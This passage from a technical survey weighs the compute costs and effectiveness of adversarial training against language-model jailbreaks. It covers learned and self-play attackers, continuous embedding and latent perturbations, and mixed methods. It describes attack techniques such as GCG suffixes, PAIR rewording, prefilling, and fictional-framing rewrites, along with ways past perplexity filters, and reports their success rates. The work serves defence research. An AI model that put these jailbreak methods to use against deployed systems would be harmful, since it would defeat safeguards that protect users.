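Compared with full searches, the attacker saves enough compute to offset its training almost immediately. It would need about 34 GPU-hours, including training, for the 2,000 prompts that *AdvPrompter* later generated for defence, while full searches would need almost 700. This is a twentyfold reduction, well short of 800-fold. Compared with R2D2's five-step searches, the attacker would not save enough compute to offset its training within a run of 4,000 attacked prompts.

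Prompts that fail should also count. If a fraction $p_{\text{search}}$ of searches and $p_{\text{gen}}$ of generated prompts succeed, the break-even number of successful prompts is

$$n^*_{\text{success}} = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{search}}/p_{\text{search}}-c_{\text{gen}}/p_{\text{gen}}}.$$

On Vicuna 7B, 99.1% of GCG searches and 33.4% of generated prompts succeeded, so the break-even stays at about 95. On Llama 2 7B Chat, only 1% of generated prompts worked, but GCG also failed on three-quarters of requests, so the break-even drops to about 23. This figure is too favorable to the learned attacker, because the formula omits the replies and judge calls needed to find the one prompt in a hundred that works. The formula also assumes that successes are spread over all the requests. Ten attempts per request broke Llama 2 on only 7.7% of requests, so a defender would collect many attacks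 on a few easy requests and none on the rest.

#### Paying for the attacker again

The formula assumes a fixed target model, but adversarial training changes the target as it proceeds. *AdvPrompter* shows how quickly an attacker becomes outdated. It fine-tuned Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B for one epoch on 2,000 generated prompts, each paired with a refusal.

| Target | Attempts per request | ASR before | ASR after |
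|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 1 | 43.3% | 0.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 6 | 81.8% | 3.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 58.7% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 93.3% | 1.9% |

These results are for requests held out of the attacker's training, and they test the defended model only against the old attacker. When the attacker trained further against the defended model, its success rate recovered to about a third of its rate against the original model. Fine-tuning had made the model harder to break, but much of the apparent robustness came from the attacker being out of date.

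To keep the attacks current, a defender therefore has to train the attacker more than once. With $r$ full retrainings, the break-even rises to $r\,n^*$. Four rounds, the number Ge and colleagues used in MART, would raise it to between 340 and 380 prompts when the alternative is a full search, which is still modest. Retraining before each of R2D2's 500 updates would raise it to more than 40,000. Continuing from the previous attacker should take less compute than starting again, so these figures are upper limits. They suggest either refreshing the attacker infrequently or using a method in which it learns from the same interactions as the defender.

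### Training attacker and defender together

Reinforcement learning makes the second option possible. A model writes several outputs, a judge scores them, and training raises the probability of the ones that scored well. The same exchange between attacker and defender can supply a score for both, so no separate search is needed. *AdvPrompter* tried reinforcement learning for its attacker in 2024 and got poor results, but several groups have succeeded with it since 2025.

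#### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model as both attacker and defender. In their method, Self-RedTeam, the model disguises a harmful or harmless request, then answers the disguised version without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A classifier decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. The attacker wins by getting a harmful reply or by provoking a refusal of a harmless request. Including harmless requests prevents the defender from winning by refusing everything.

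Liu and colleagues also prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither role can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender's responses are safe under the reward model for every prompt the attacker could find. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero and that any score of at least zero is safe. The defender can always refuse, so it scores at least zero against the attacker's chosen prompts. Those are the worst prompts available for the defender, so it must also score at least zero on the others. The result covers strange suffixes as well as readable prompts if the attacker could find them, but a language model that learns to reword requests is unlikely to produce a GCG suffix. Actual training runs also stop well short of equilibrium.

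For each exchange, the method needs one attacking text, one reply and the classifier's outputs. If both texts are about equally long, the attack uses roughly half of the compute for generation and updates. That is a large share compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but GCG's search used more than 99% even with a single step per update.

#### Two models

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that one set of weights should not serve as both attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted to is itself unsafe. Their method, AdvGame, uses two separate models. It also avoids a zero-sum objective, under which the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little. The attacker instead tries to make the defender treat harmful requests as harmless and harmless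 ones as harmful.

For each request, AdvGame samples two attacks and two replies to each. A judge compares the two replies to each attack, then compares the two attacks using the better reply to each. It also checks that both attacks still have the original meaning. The experiments on Llama used a judge with 70 billion parameters. Generation takes little compute, but if each comparison involves 1,000 tokens, the three comparisons take $4.2\times10^{14}$ FLOPs, more than a single GCG step takes on an eight-billion-parameter model.

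*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each output relative to others written for the same request. Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable for this purpose. The new method, AdvGRPO, first trains the attacker alone, then alternates ten training steps for the attacker with ten for the defender. Half of the requests in the defender's batches are harmless, and the defender earns a reward for answering those helpfully.

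AdvGRPO's runs used four A100s and up to 500 joint training steps. If each step covers four requests with eight attacks apiece, a run produces at most 16,000 attacks, each with a reply. Even at the maximum permitted lengths, two seven-billion-parameter models could generate this text with about $2.3\times10^{17}$ FLOPs, less than the compute of one and a half full GCG searches. The weight updates take several times more, and about half of them train the attacker. The estimate also omits the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose size is not public. A FLOP count for AdvGRPO is therefore incomplete, like one for a downloaded attack collection, because much of the work happens on someone else's hardware.

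#### Results for the defended models

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the three methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, taking the results for the two older methods from the AdvGame paper. The first four columns show attack success rates on existing prompt collections. WildJailbreak contains adversarial rewrites of harmful requests, and DAN contains jailbreaks that people shared online. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

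| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

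AdvGame gives the strongest protection, but it also refuses more harmless requests in this test, so some of its lead may come from refusing more in general. On harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, however, AdvGame answered 94.4% and AdvGRPO with the larger attacker answered 88.8%. Self-RedTeam does poorly here, although Liu and colleagues report reductions in attack success of up to 95% in their own tests.

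The two AdvGRPO rows show that using less compute for the attacker can weaken the defence. Doubling the attacker's size lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak by about ten points. Skipping the attacker's initial training, which also saves compute, raised that rate from 21.8% to 32.1% on average over three runs. The size of this effect is uncertain because the runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 16.9 points). A plausible explanation is that an untrained attacker rarely wins, so the defender gets high rewards without having to learn anything.

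These collections are fixed sets of prompts, and the AdvPrompter experiment shows that a defence can look much better against old attacks than against a retrained attacker. However, Paulus and colleagues report that AdvGame also resisted strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defences.

### Which attacks the cheap generators miss

The main objection to low-compute generators is that they save compute by covering fewer kinds of attack. Compute-heavy search has this problem too. R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, protected the model far better against suffix attacks than against TAP. Training on natural-language attacks may instead protect a model better against those attacks than against suffixes. *Risk Under Pressure* compared Qwen3-4B with SafeRL, a version of that model trained with reinforcement learning on natural-language attacks. Each attack had at most ten steps.

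| Attack | Qwen3-4B | SafeRL version |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreak templates | 86% | 83% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| GCG | 36% | 67% |

Training lowered PAIR's success rate by 23 points and raised GCG's by 31. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the training attacks and GCG, whose suffixes look nothing like ordinary prompts. A mismatch would explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable. In the same paper, Tulu 3, an openly documented model, also became easier to break with GCG during later training that was not specifically about safety. The success rate rose from 31% after supervised fine-tuning to 52% after preference training and 54% after reinforcement learning. Some of SafeRL's weakness may therefore come from reinforcement learning in general, not from the choice of attacks.

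Paulus and colleagues limit their method to natural-language attacks and propose handling the rest with a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. This is reasonable for plain GCG, because its suffixes had a perplexity above 90,000 in *AdvPrompter*'s measurements on Vicuna 7B, compared with about 12 for the learned attacker's.

Other suffix searches get past such a filter more easily. BEAST draws its tokens from the model's own predictions, so its suffixes are more probable. A filter set to pass every ordinary request in the test set reduced its success rate on Vicuna only from 89% to 70%. The filter also has to run alongside the model, so someone who downloads the weights can leave it out, whereas robustness from adversarial training is in the weights.

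Attacks written in natural language can still cover a narrow range. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker presented almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel. They explain that GRPO rewards any framing that works reliably and provides no incentive to find others. A bonus for less predictable wording made superficial changes to the prompts, such as mentioning documentaries and training courses as well as novels, but lowered the attack success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. A second technique barely changed the variety or the success rate. The researchers suggest that this narrowness may explain why the defended model still complied with 24% of the DAN prompts.

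That explanation is less certain than it seems, because their controlled study of variety used attackers trained against a fixed target, GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues saw the same collapse against a fixed defender, and found that attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning when attacker and defender trained together. A moving defender may prevent some of the collapse, since a framing stops working once the defender learns to refuse it. Yet DAN attacks succeeded more often against Self-RedTeam, which has a moving defender, than against any other trained model in the comparison. Varied attacks are evidently not enough if they are weak or the defender learns little from them.

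Bullwinkel and colleagues propose rewarding new strategies instead of new wording, giving the attacker several sets of instructions, and adding jailbreaks from outside sources to the defender's training. Adding outside jailbreaks requires no new search, and existing suffix attacks could be added in the same way. A defender could also mix attack methods. By the FLOP estimates, a single 500-step GCG search uses as much compute as about 85 PAIR attacks of 20 steps each, or 19 BEAST searches. If GCG generated only one prompt in a hundred and PAIR generated the rest, GCG would still use almost half of the compute for generating attacks.

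## Replacing text search with continuous perturbations

GCG takes up a large share of the compute even when it supplies only one prompt in a hundred, because it has to test token swaps on the model one at a time. A defender can avoid this search by attacking the model's internal vectors instead of its text input. Gradient steps can adjust these vectors directly, much as image attacks adjust pixels, and about ten steps per update are enough. The saving is only useful if a model that resists these perturbations, which no user could type, also resists text attacks.

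### What the attacker may change

Xhonneux and colleagues proposed this for chat models in 2024 under the name CAT, for continuous adversarial training. In a suffix attack, the attacker appends $m$ tokens of any kind and leaves the request alone. In CAT, the attacker appends nothing but may shift the embedding of every token in the request by a small distance. For a request $x$ with embeddings $E(x)$, the two sets of permitted inputs are

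$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{suffix}}(x)=\{x\oplus s : s\in\mathcal{V}^m\},\qquad \mathcal{S}_{\text{cont}}(x)=\{E(x)+\delta : \|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon \text{ for every token } i\},$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary, $\oplus$ means appending, and $\epsilon$ is the radius of the ball around each embedding.

The new set of attacks doesn't contain the old one, although people often call this change a relaxation of the threat model. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\epsilon$ relative to the average size of a model's token embeddings, at 5% for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. A ball that small will rarely reach the embedding of another token, so the set contains almost no real text besides the request itself, and it contains no suffixes. The attacker does gain finer control. Each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so a 30-token request has more than 120,000 numbers to adjust, and one gradient step adjusts them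 all. Robustness to these shifts doesn't by definition imply robustness to suffixes, so the evidence for CAT has to come from experiments.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes the same kind of change deeper in the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed the hidden vectors at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of Llama 2 7B, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer. They perturbed only the vectors at the positions of the request. They reasoned that hidden vectors represent more abstract features than embeddings, so training against attacks on hidden vectors might reach the parts of the network responsible for a harmful behaviour.

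Xhonneux and colleagues proposed CAT, which attacks embeddings instead of text, because they judged that text attacks took too much compute to run during training, especially on large datasets. Researchers used LAT for other reasons. Casper and colleagues, who applied it to language models earlier in 2024, wanted to defend against backdoors and kinds of attack that a developer had not foreseen. Sheshadri and colleagues worried that fine-tuning suppresses harmful abilities without removing them, and they used LAT to remove backdoors and unlearn dangerous knowledge as well as to defend against jailbreaks. For them, the lower compute was a side benefit. Researchers had also perturbed embeddings in older models such as BERT, mainly to improve accuracy on new data.

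### The inner loop

A CAT update uses a batch of 64 examples, of which eight are harmful requests and 56 are ordinary conversations. It goes as follows:

1. Run the model on each harmful request together with a harmful reply, and compute the gradient with respect to the request's embeddings.
2. Shift the embeddings in the direction that makes the harmful reply more probable, and pull back any shift that has left the ball.
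3. Repeat these two steps until the attack has taken ten steps.
4. Update the weights on the perturbed requests and the ordinary conversations.

CAT uses slightly modified versions of R2D2's losses. A variant called CAPO uses a preference loss that compares the model with its original version, so it does not need to train on ordinary conversations.

He and colleagues estimate the compute for one training example of $T$ tokens, with $k$ attack steps on a model of $N$ parameters, as

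$$C_{\text{CAT}} \approx \underbrace{4kNT}_{\text{search}} + \underbrace{8NT}_{\text{update}} = (4k+8)NT.$$

Each attack step runs a forward pass and a backward pass to the embeddings, which take $2NT$ each. The update runs a forward and a backward pass on each version of the example, clean and perturbed. This takes less than the usual $6NT$ per version because CAT trains only small added matrices (LoRA) and doesn't compute gradients for the original weights.

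With ten steps, the total is $48NT$. On Llama 3.1 8B with 512 tokens, that comes to $1.8\times10^{14}$ FLOPs, a little over half of Beyer and colleagues' estimate for a single GCG step.

Search still takes most of CAT's compute, with ten steps accounting for 40 of the 48 units, or 83%. He and colleagues ran LAT with eight steps, and for Llama 3.1 8B their formula gives $29.5NT$ for the search and $14NT$ for the update, a search share of 68%. The share is lower partly because their version of LAT updates all the weights, so the update takes more compute. With ten steps, LAT would need about $51NT$, slightly more than CAT.

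These shares describe a run that attacks every example, as He and colleagues did with their classifiers. CAT's runs on chat models attack only the harmful examples, which are one in eight. Based on the pass counts of Xhonneux and colleagues, search accounts for about 53% of the passes in a CAT run and 83% in a CAPO run, where every example is harmful. Removing the attack would therefore cut the passes in a CAT run by only about half.

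#### One step instead of ten

Xhonneux and colleagues also tried CAPO with a single attack step equal to the ball's radius. By the formula above, using one step instead of ten cuts the compute per example from $48NT$ to $12NT$. On Gemma 2B, a small Google model, one-step training lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps. Scores on general-knowledge tests fell somewhat more than with ten steps.

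This result is encouraging because one-step training has failed for images, where networks learned to resist only the one-step attack. Here the model was tested with GCG, a different attack from the one used in training, so resistance to the training attack alone cannot explain the result. However, the test covered only one model and 40 requests, and it did not include attacks that reword the request.

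### How much compute the change saves

Published ratios of R2D2's compute to that of continuous training range from about 5 to more than 700, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2 uses 128.5 times as many passes as their continuous method to attack one prompt, and 299 times as many over the whole training run. The table shows where these ratios come from.

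| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to attack one prompt | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Prompts attacked in the whole run | 64,000 | 6,240 | 23,040 |
| Passes in the whole run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| R2D2's total as a multiple | 1 | 708 | 299.5 |

The figure of 299 is therefore R2D2's total divided by CAPO's. Dividing R2D2's total by CAT's instead gives 708. CAT resembles R2D2 more closely than CAPO does because it also trains on ordinary conversations.

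Both totals combine the effects of a search that uses less compute and a shorter training run. In this count, R2D2 attacks ten times as many prompts as CAT and almost three times as many as CAPO. A defender could also shorten an R2D2 run while keeping its text attack, so only the 128.5 figure isolates the effect of changing the attack.

The count for R2D2 is also probably too high, given the running time Mazeika and colleagues reported. A more plausible range is 10 to 41 million passes, which lowers the ratio to 44 to 177 for CAT and 19 to 75 for CAPO.

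#### Time and money

Sheshadri and colleagues ran both kinds of training on Llama 2 7B. Their best defence perturbed both the embeddings and the hidden vectors. R2D2 needed more than 700 times as many passes as this defence, but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours.

*MIXAT* (2025), which introduces a method that mixes text attacks with continuous ones, gives the cost of training a seven-billion-parameter model with R2D2 and with two continuous methods, CAT and LAT, for which the model is Zephyr 7B. R2D2 costs \$192, based on its developers' report of 16 hours on eight A100s. CAT costs \$20 for six hours and 40 minutes on two A100s, and LAT costs \$8.30 for an hour and 40 minutes on one H200, a newer and more expensive GPU.

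| Source | R2D2 compared with | Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | embedding and hidden-vector attacks | passes | 729 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | embedding and hidden-vector attacks | GPU-hours | 36 |
| *MIXAT* | LAT | dollars | 23 |
| *MIXAT* | CAT | dollars | 9.6 |
| He and colleagues | LAT, on classifiers | FLOPs per example | 5 to 22 |

The drop from 729 to 36 may partly reflect a corrected pass count. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated passes using Xhonneux and colleagues' method, so they may have used the same count of 320,000 GCG steps. At 1.3 seconds per step, the fastest published time for a standard search, that many steps would take 116 GPU-hours, but their R2D2 run used eight GPUs for less than 12 hours, or under 96 GPU-hours.

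The passes also differ in length. GCG can cache the request and process only about 43 tokens per candidate, while an attack on the embeddings changes the request and must process all of it each time. With the prompt lengths implied by Beyer and colleagues' accounting, five GCG steps take about 26 times as many FLOPs as ten continuous steps, instead of 128.5 times.

Differences in GPU utilization narrow the gap further, because GCG's hundreds of candidates form a large batch that keeps a GPU busy, while the ten steps of a continuous attack have to run one after another on a few short requests.

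Continuous methods reduce only the compute used by the attack. In R2D2, by the same pass count, the attack takes 99% of the passes, so shrinking it removes most of them. Once the attack has shrunk a hundredfold, training on ordinary conversations, loading data and updating weights take up much of the remaining time, and shortening the attack further would not speed up those steps.

The dollar figures also include savings unrelated to the attack. R2D2 updated every weight of the model, while CAT updated only LoRA matrices on a model compressed to four bits per weight. A defender could also use LoRA and four-bit compression when training on text, so the price advantage of continuous attacks may be smaller than a factor of 9.6 for runs like these.

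By contrast, Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,567.8 seconds for an R2D2 update and 3.2 seconds for a CAT update, a ratio of 490, which is higher than the ratio of passes per update. The 3.2 seconds looks too low, because Xhonneux and colleagues give the same time for CAPO, which by their own formula takes five times as many passes per update. A CAT update also took much longer in *MIXAT*'s runs, at about 63 A100-seconds. Still, CAT can be fast. Fu and Wang used it to train models of seven to eight billion parameters in 13 to 16 minutes each, though running times depend on the GPU and the number of updates.

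The ratio of 36 is the most informative figure for chat models, because the same group timed both methods on the same model. A reduction of that size makes adversarial training feasible on one GPU, but it is well short of the "orders of magnitude" estimated by counting passes.

### Does the robustness carry over to text?

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five chat models with CAT and attacked them with text. The table gives the attacks' success rates on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, before and after training.

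| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

GCG's success rate fell sharply on every model, although none of them was trained on adversarial suffixes. The results for PAIR, which rewords the request, were much less consistent. CAT hardly helped Mistral against PAIR and didn't help Phi-3 at all, while CAPO cut PAIR's success rate on Phi-3 to 0%.

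With 40 requests, each one changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and the attacks involve randomness. *MIXAT* reports three runs of PAIR against the same CAT-trained Zephyr, with success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%. A single run of PAIR is therefore weak evidence that one defence is better than another. The falls in GCG's success rate, however, are too large to be due to chance.

The perturbations do seem to cause the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO's training without any attack, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3, a change of one request for each model. They also checked that training had not simply made gradients useless to an attacker, and found that an embedding attack with no limit on its size still broke every model.

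Sheshadri and colleagues made a similar comparison on Llama 3 8B but got a different outcome. They first applied ordinary refusal training, then added perturbations of the embeddings and hidden vectors.

| Training | PAIR | GCG | Prefilled reply | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 19.7% | 48.8% | 0 |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 3.9% | 13.5% | 1 |
| With continuous attacks | 3.3% | 0.9% | 6.8% | 9 |

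In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. Refusal training alone, with a ninth of the compute, removed most of the vulnerability to GCG and to prefilling. The continuous attacks removed most of the remaining vulnerability, and only they helped against PAIR. The defender's gain from the inner search therefore depends on how much refusal training has already achieved, which may be a lot on some models.

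On Llama 2, the combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one of Sheshadri and colleagues' measures of robustness and general ability. This is the most direct evidence that a defender can stop using text search without losing robustness.

#### A correlation of 0.99

Xhonneux and colleagues also asked whether a model's resistance to continuous attacks predicts its resistance to GCG. Across versions of Gemma trained with CAPO, the losses reached by the continuous attack and by GCG had a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075). They conclude that continuous attacks could replace GCG for evaluating a model, using less compute.

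The correlation and its p-value together imply that the correlation was calculated from four models. With four points and no real relationship, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely under the standard test, so the p-value is one minus the size of the correlation. A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9925. With five models, a correlation of 0.99 would have given a p-value of about 0.001.

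Four versions of one small model are weak evidence for the conclusion. They presumably differed mainly in how strongly the training pushed for robustness, and stronger training would tend to raise both losses together. The result supports using the continuous attack to rank versions of Gemma by their resistance to GCG. The data don't show whether the attack could also rank different models or predict resistance to reworded requests.

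#### Later tests on six models

Fu and Wang tested CAT more thoroughly in 2026, on six models with 100 harmful requests and five attempts per jailbreak prompt. GCG's success rate ranged from 11% to 85% across the models before training and from 3% to 24% afterwards. PAIR's range fell from 21%–64% to 4%–15%. Llama 2 7B was an exception for some suffix attacks. BEAST's success rate on it fell only from 18.2% to 17.2%, and GCQ's rose from 5.6% to 8%.

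The side effects were larger than the original experiments had suggested. Fu and Wang gave models ordinary instructions and measured how often a judge preferred their answers to Davinci003's. The rate fell from 91% to 16% for Mistral 7B and from 77% to 37% for Vicuna 7B, but by only 14 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B.

### A theory of why it works

Fu and Wang also give the first theoretical explanation of why shifting embeddings should protect against changes to text. They study the same kind of simplified transformer as the work on suffix length, again with $N$ worked examples as input, and add an embedding matrix $W^E$ that turns each example's input into an embedding.

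During training, the attacker may shift the embedding of each worked example by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, the attacker works on the raw inputs instead, and may shift the last $M$ of them by up to $\rho$. The theorem therefore covers an attack that differs from the one in training, which is what makes it relevant to CAT. As in the earlier work, Fu and Wang replace the training loss with an upper bound that they can minimise exactly. For the resulting model, they prove that the error under attack is at most

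$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W^E$, which measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of them.

A larger training radius $\epsilon$ lowers the first term. This is consistent with the claim that perturbing embeddings protects against changes to the input, but the theorem gives only an upper bound on the error. The second term also remains however large $\epsilon$ becomes, and the singular values may change with $\epsilon$ because they belong to the trained matrix.

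The formula for the trained model's predictions also shows that, for a given embedding matrix, raising $\epsilon$ shrinks every prediction towards zero. This is an undesirable way to become robust. A model that always predicts zero cannot be misled by altered examples, just as a chat model that refuses every request cannot be jailbroken.

The obvious experiment would be to vary the radius on a real model. Fu and Wang kept it at 0.05 in their main experiments. Xhonneux and colleagues varied it, but their accounts of the results conflict. They write in the main text that a larger radius gave more robustness and less utility. But in the appendix they report that GCG's loss fell from about 14.9 to nearly zero as the radius grew from 0.0125 to 0.1, which would mean the attack became easier.

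#### Evening out the embedding matrix

In the bound, large singular values raise the numerator, and a very small one lowers the denominator. Fu and Wang therefore propose ER-CAT, which adds a penalty to CAT's loss:

$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2.$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the average singular value of the model's embedding matrix and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. It raised training time by 9% to 36%.

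| Model | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | Preferred answers, CAT | Preferred answers, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Fu and Wang interpret these results as a better trade-off between robustness and utility. Vicuna and Mistral kept much more of their usefulness but were somewhat less robust, while Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 became more robust and lost little usefulness. Llama 3.1 8B lost 16 points of usefulness and gained one point of robustness against GCG.

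The gains are hard to attribute to the penalty because the two methods also differed in the weight of the adversarial loss, which was 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT. A lower weight pushes the model less towards refusing and could by itself explain why Vicuna and Mistral stayed more useful and became slightly easier to attack. Fu and Wang were surprised that changing $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1 made little consistent difference to robustness or utility. They suggest that the optimiser cancels the effect because it normalises gradients. But it normalises the combined gradient, so the balance between the penalty and the other losses should still matter. A run with a weight of 0.1 and no penalty would show whether the penalty contributed to the gains.

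### Making the continuous search cheaper

Because search still uses more compute than any other part, He and colleagues set out in July 2026 to further reduce the compute LAT needs for both attacks and model updates.

The update freezes the model and trains only a small correction to its hidden vectors at one layer. The correction acts within 64 dimensions of the hidden vector and covers the last 20 tokens of the input. It has between 0.0066% and 0.0203% as many parameters as the model. Freezing the weights cuts the compute for the update from $14NT$ to between $6NT$ and $7NT$.

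For the attack, He and colleagues build a smaller stand-in for the model by removing a quarter of the neurons in its MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. They use the stand-in to find the perturbation, then train the full model on that perturbation. The method works only if an attack on the stand-in also works on the full model, so the choice of neurons matters. They score each neuron by its activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and remove those with the lowest scores.

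On the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, removing a quarter of the neurons this way cut the FLOPs of a training step by about 20%, and GCG's success rate against the trained model rose from 26% to 33%. Removing half raised the success rate to 89%, and removing a quarter at random raised it to 95%, about the same as with no defence.

The table gives the results on IMDB film reviews. Each cell shows the compute per 512-token training example, in trillions of FLOPs, followed by GCG's success rate.

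| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 3,750 / 58% | 331 / 35% | 162 / 19% |
| CAT | 185 / 8% | 76 / 35% | 32 / 19% |
| LAT | 167 / 2% | 66 / 10% | 29 / 14% |
| LAT with both savings | 140 / 15% | 39 / 26% | 20 / 33% |

Together, the two changes saved 29.6% of LAT's FLOPs on average. The figure of 140 trillion for Llama looks too high, because He and colleagues' formula gives that number for an unpruned stand-in. With a quarter of the neurons removed, it should be closer to 118 trillion, which would raise the average saving to about 34%.

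Either way, robustness fell considerably. GCG's success rate rose by 13 to 19 points, while the change saved less than half of the compute. Moving from R2D2 to LAT had saved far more and also lowered the success rate. Search's share of the compute also rose, to between 76% and 81%, because the compute for the update shrank by a larger proportion than the compute for the attack.

R2D2 needed between 5 and 22 times as much compute as LAT per example, a smaller gap than in the comparisons of passes. This version of R2D2 reuses its search results. It attacks 200 examples per round with 128 candidates per step, then trains on the stored results for 200 updates. With eight examples per update, each result is used about eight times. Llama used batches of four, so each result was used only about four times, which partly explains its much higher ratio.

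The test attack in these experiments was weak. GCG ran for only ten steps with 128 candidates on each of 100 examples, a tiny fraction of a standard search. Its 2% success rate shows that LAT withstood a brief attack, but a longer one might succeed more often.

On two other tasks, He and colleagues trained only Pythia.

| Task | No defence | R2D2 | LAT | LAT with both savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
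| EnronSpam (spotting spam) | 96% | 11% | 29% | 8% |
| PasswordMatch (short synthetic texts) | 92% | 4% | 88% | 52% |

LAT failed almost completely on PasswordMatch, while R2D2 nearly eliminated the weakness. PasswordMatch inputs are 12 to 20 tokens long, so a ten-token suffix lengthens them by at least half. He and colleagues conclude that training on hidden vectors transfers poorly to suffixes about as long as the prompt. Small shifts to existing vectors apparently don't prepare a model well for an input that changes this much, and for such attacks the model had to train on actual text.

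## Combining text attacks with continuous perturbations

Training on perturbed embeddings protects a model well against GCG but much less reliably against attacks that reword the request. *MIXAT* ran seven attacks on the same 40 harmful requests from HarmBench: the plain request, PAP, TAP, PAIR, AutoDAN, GCG and a collection of human-written jailbreaks. GCG broke a CAT-trained Zephyr 7B on only 5% of the requests, but at least one of the seven attacks broke it on 70%.

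### Counting any successful attack

The 70% is an at-least-one ASR, the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack in a set succeeds. For a set $G$ of attacks and $n$ requests,

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{g\in G}s_{g,i},$$

where $s_{g,i}$ is 1 if attack $g$ succeeds on request $i$ and 0 otherwise. The result can't be lower than the ASR of the best single attack. For CAT, that was 42.5%, so different attacks must have broken different requests.

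Attackers can switch methods, so it is useful to measure how often at least one attack succeeds. This can reverse a ranking based on a single attack. R2D2 looks safer than CAT when tested with GCG, which never succeeded against R2D2. But PAP succeeded against R2D2 65% of the time, and the success rate for at least one attack was 77.5%.

The measure rises whenever the evaluator adds an attack, so two figures are comparable only if they come from the same set of attacks. It also varies with the randomness of each attack. Three rounds of attacks on the same CAT model gave 70%, 40% and 55%, and the headline figure is the highest of these. A larger test on 240 requests, without GCG, gave 56%. There is therefore better evidence that CAT leaves about half of harmful requests open to some attack than that it leaves 70% open.

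### Perturbing a rewritten request

MixAT, the method that the paper introduces, adds one step to CAT:

1. With probability $\alpha$, normally one half, replace the harmful requests in a batch with PAP rewrites, each using one of 40 persuasion techniques drawn at random. Otherwise leave the requests as they are.
2. Run ten gradient steps on the embeddings of the resulting prompts, as in CAT.
3. Update the LoRA weights with the same losses as CAT.

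Write $\mathcal{R}(x)$ for the possible rewrites of a request $x$, and $\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)$ for the small shifts of its embeddings that CAT allows. The paper compares MixAT with PAP-AT, which trains on rewrites alone, and with DualAT, which alternates between unperturbed rewrites and perturbed plain requests. The three methods draw their training inputs from

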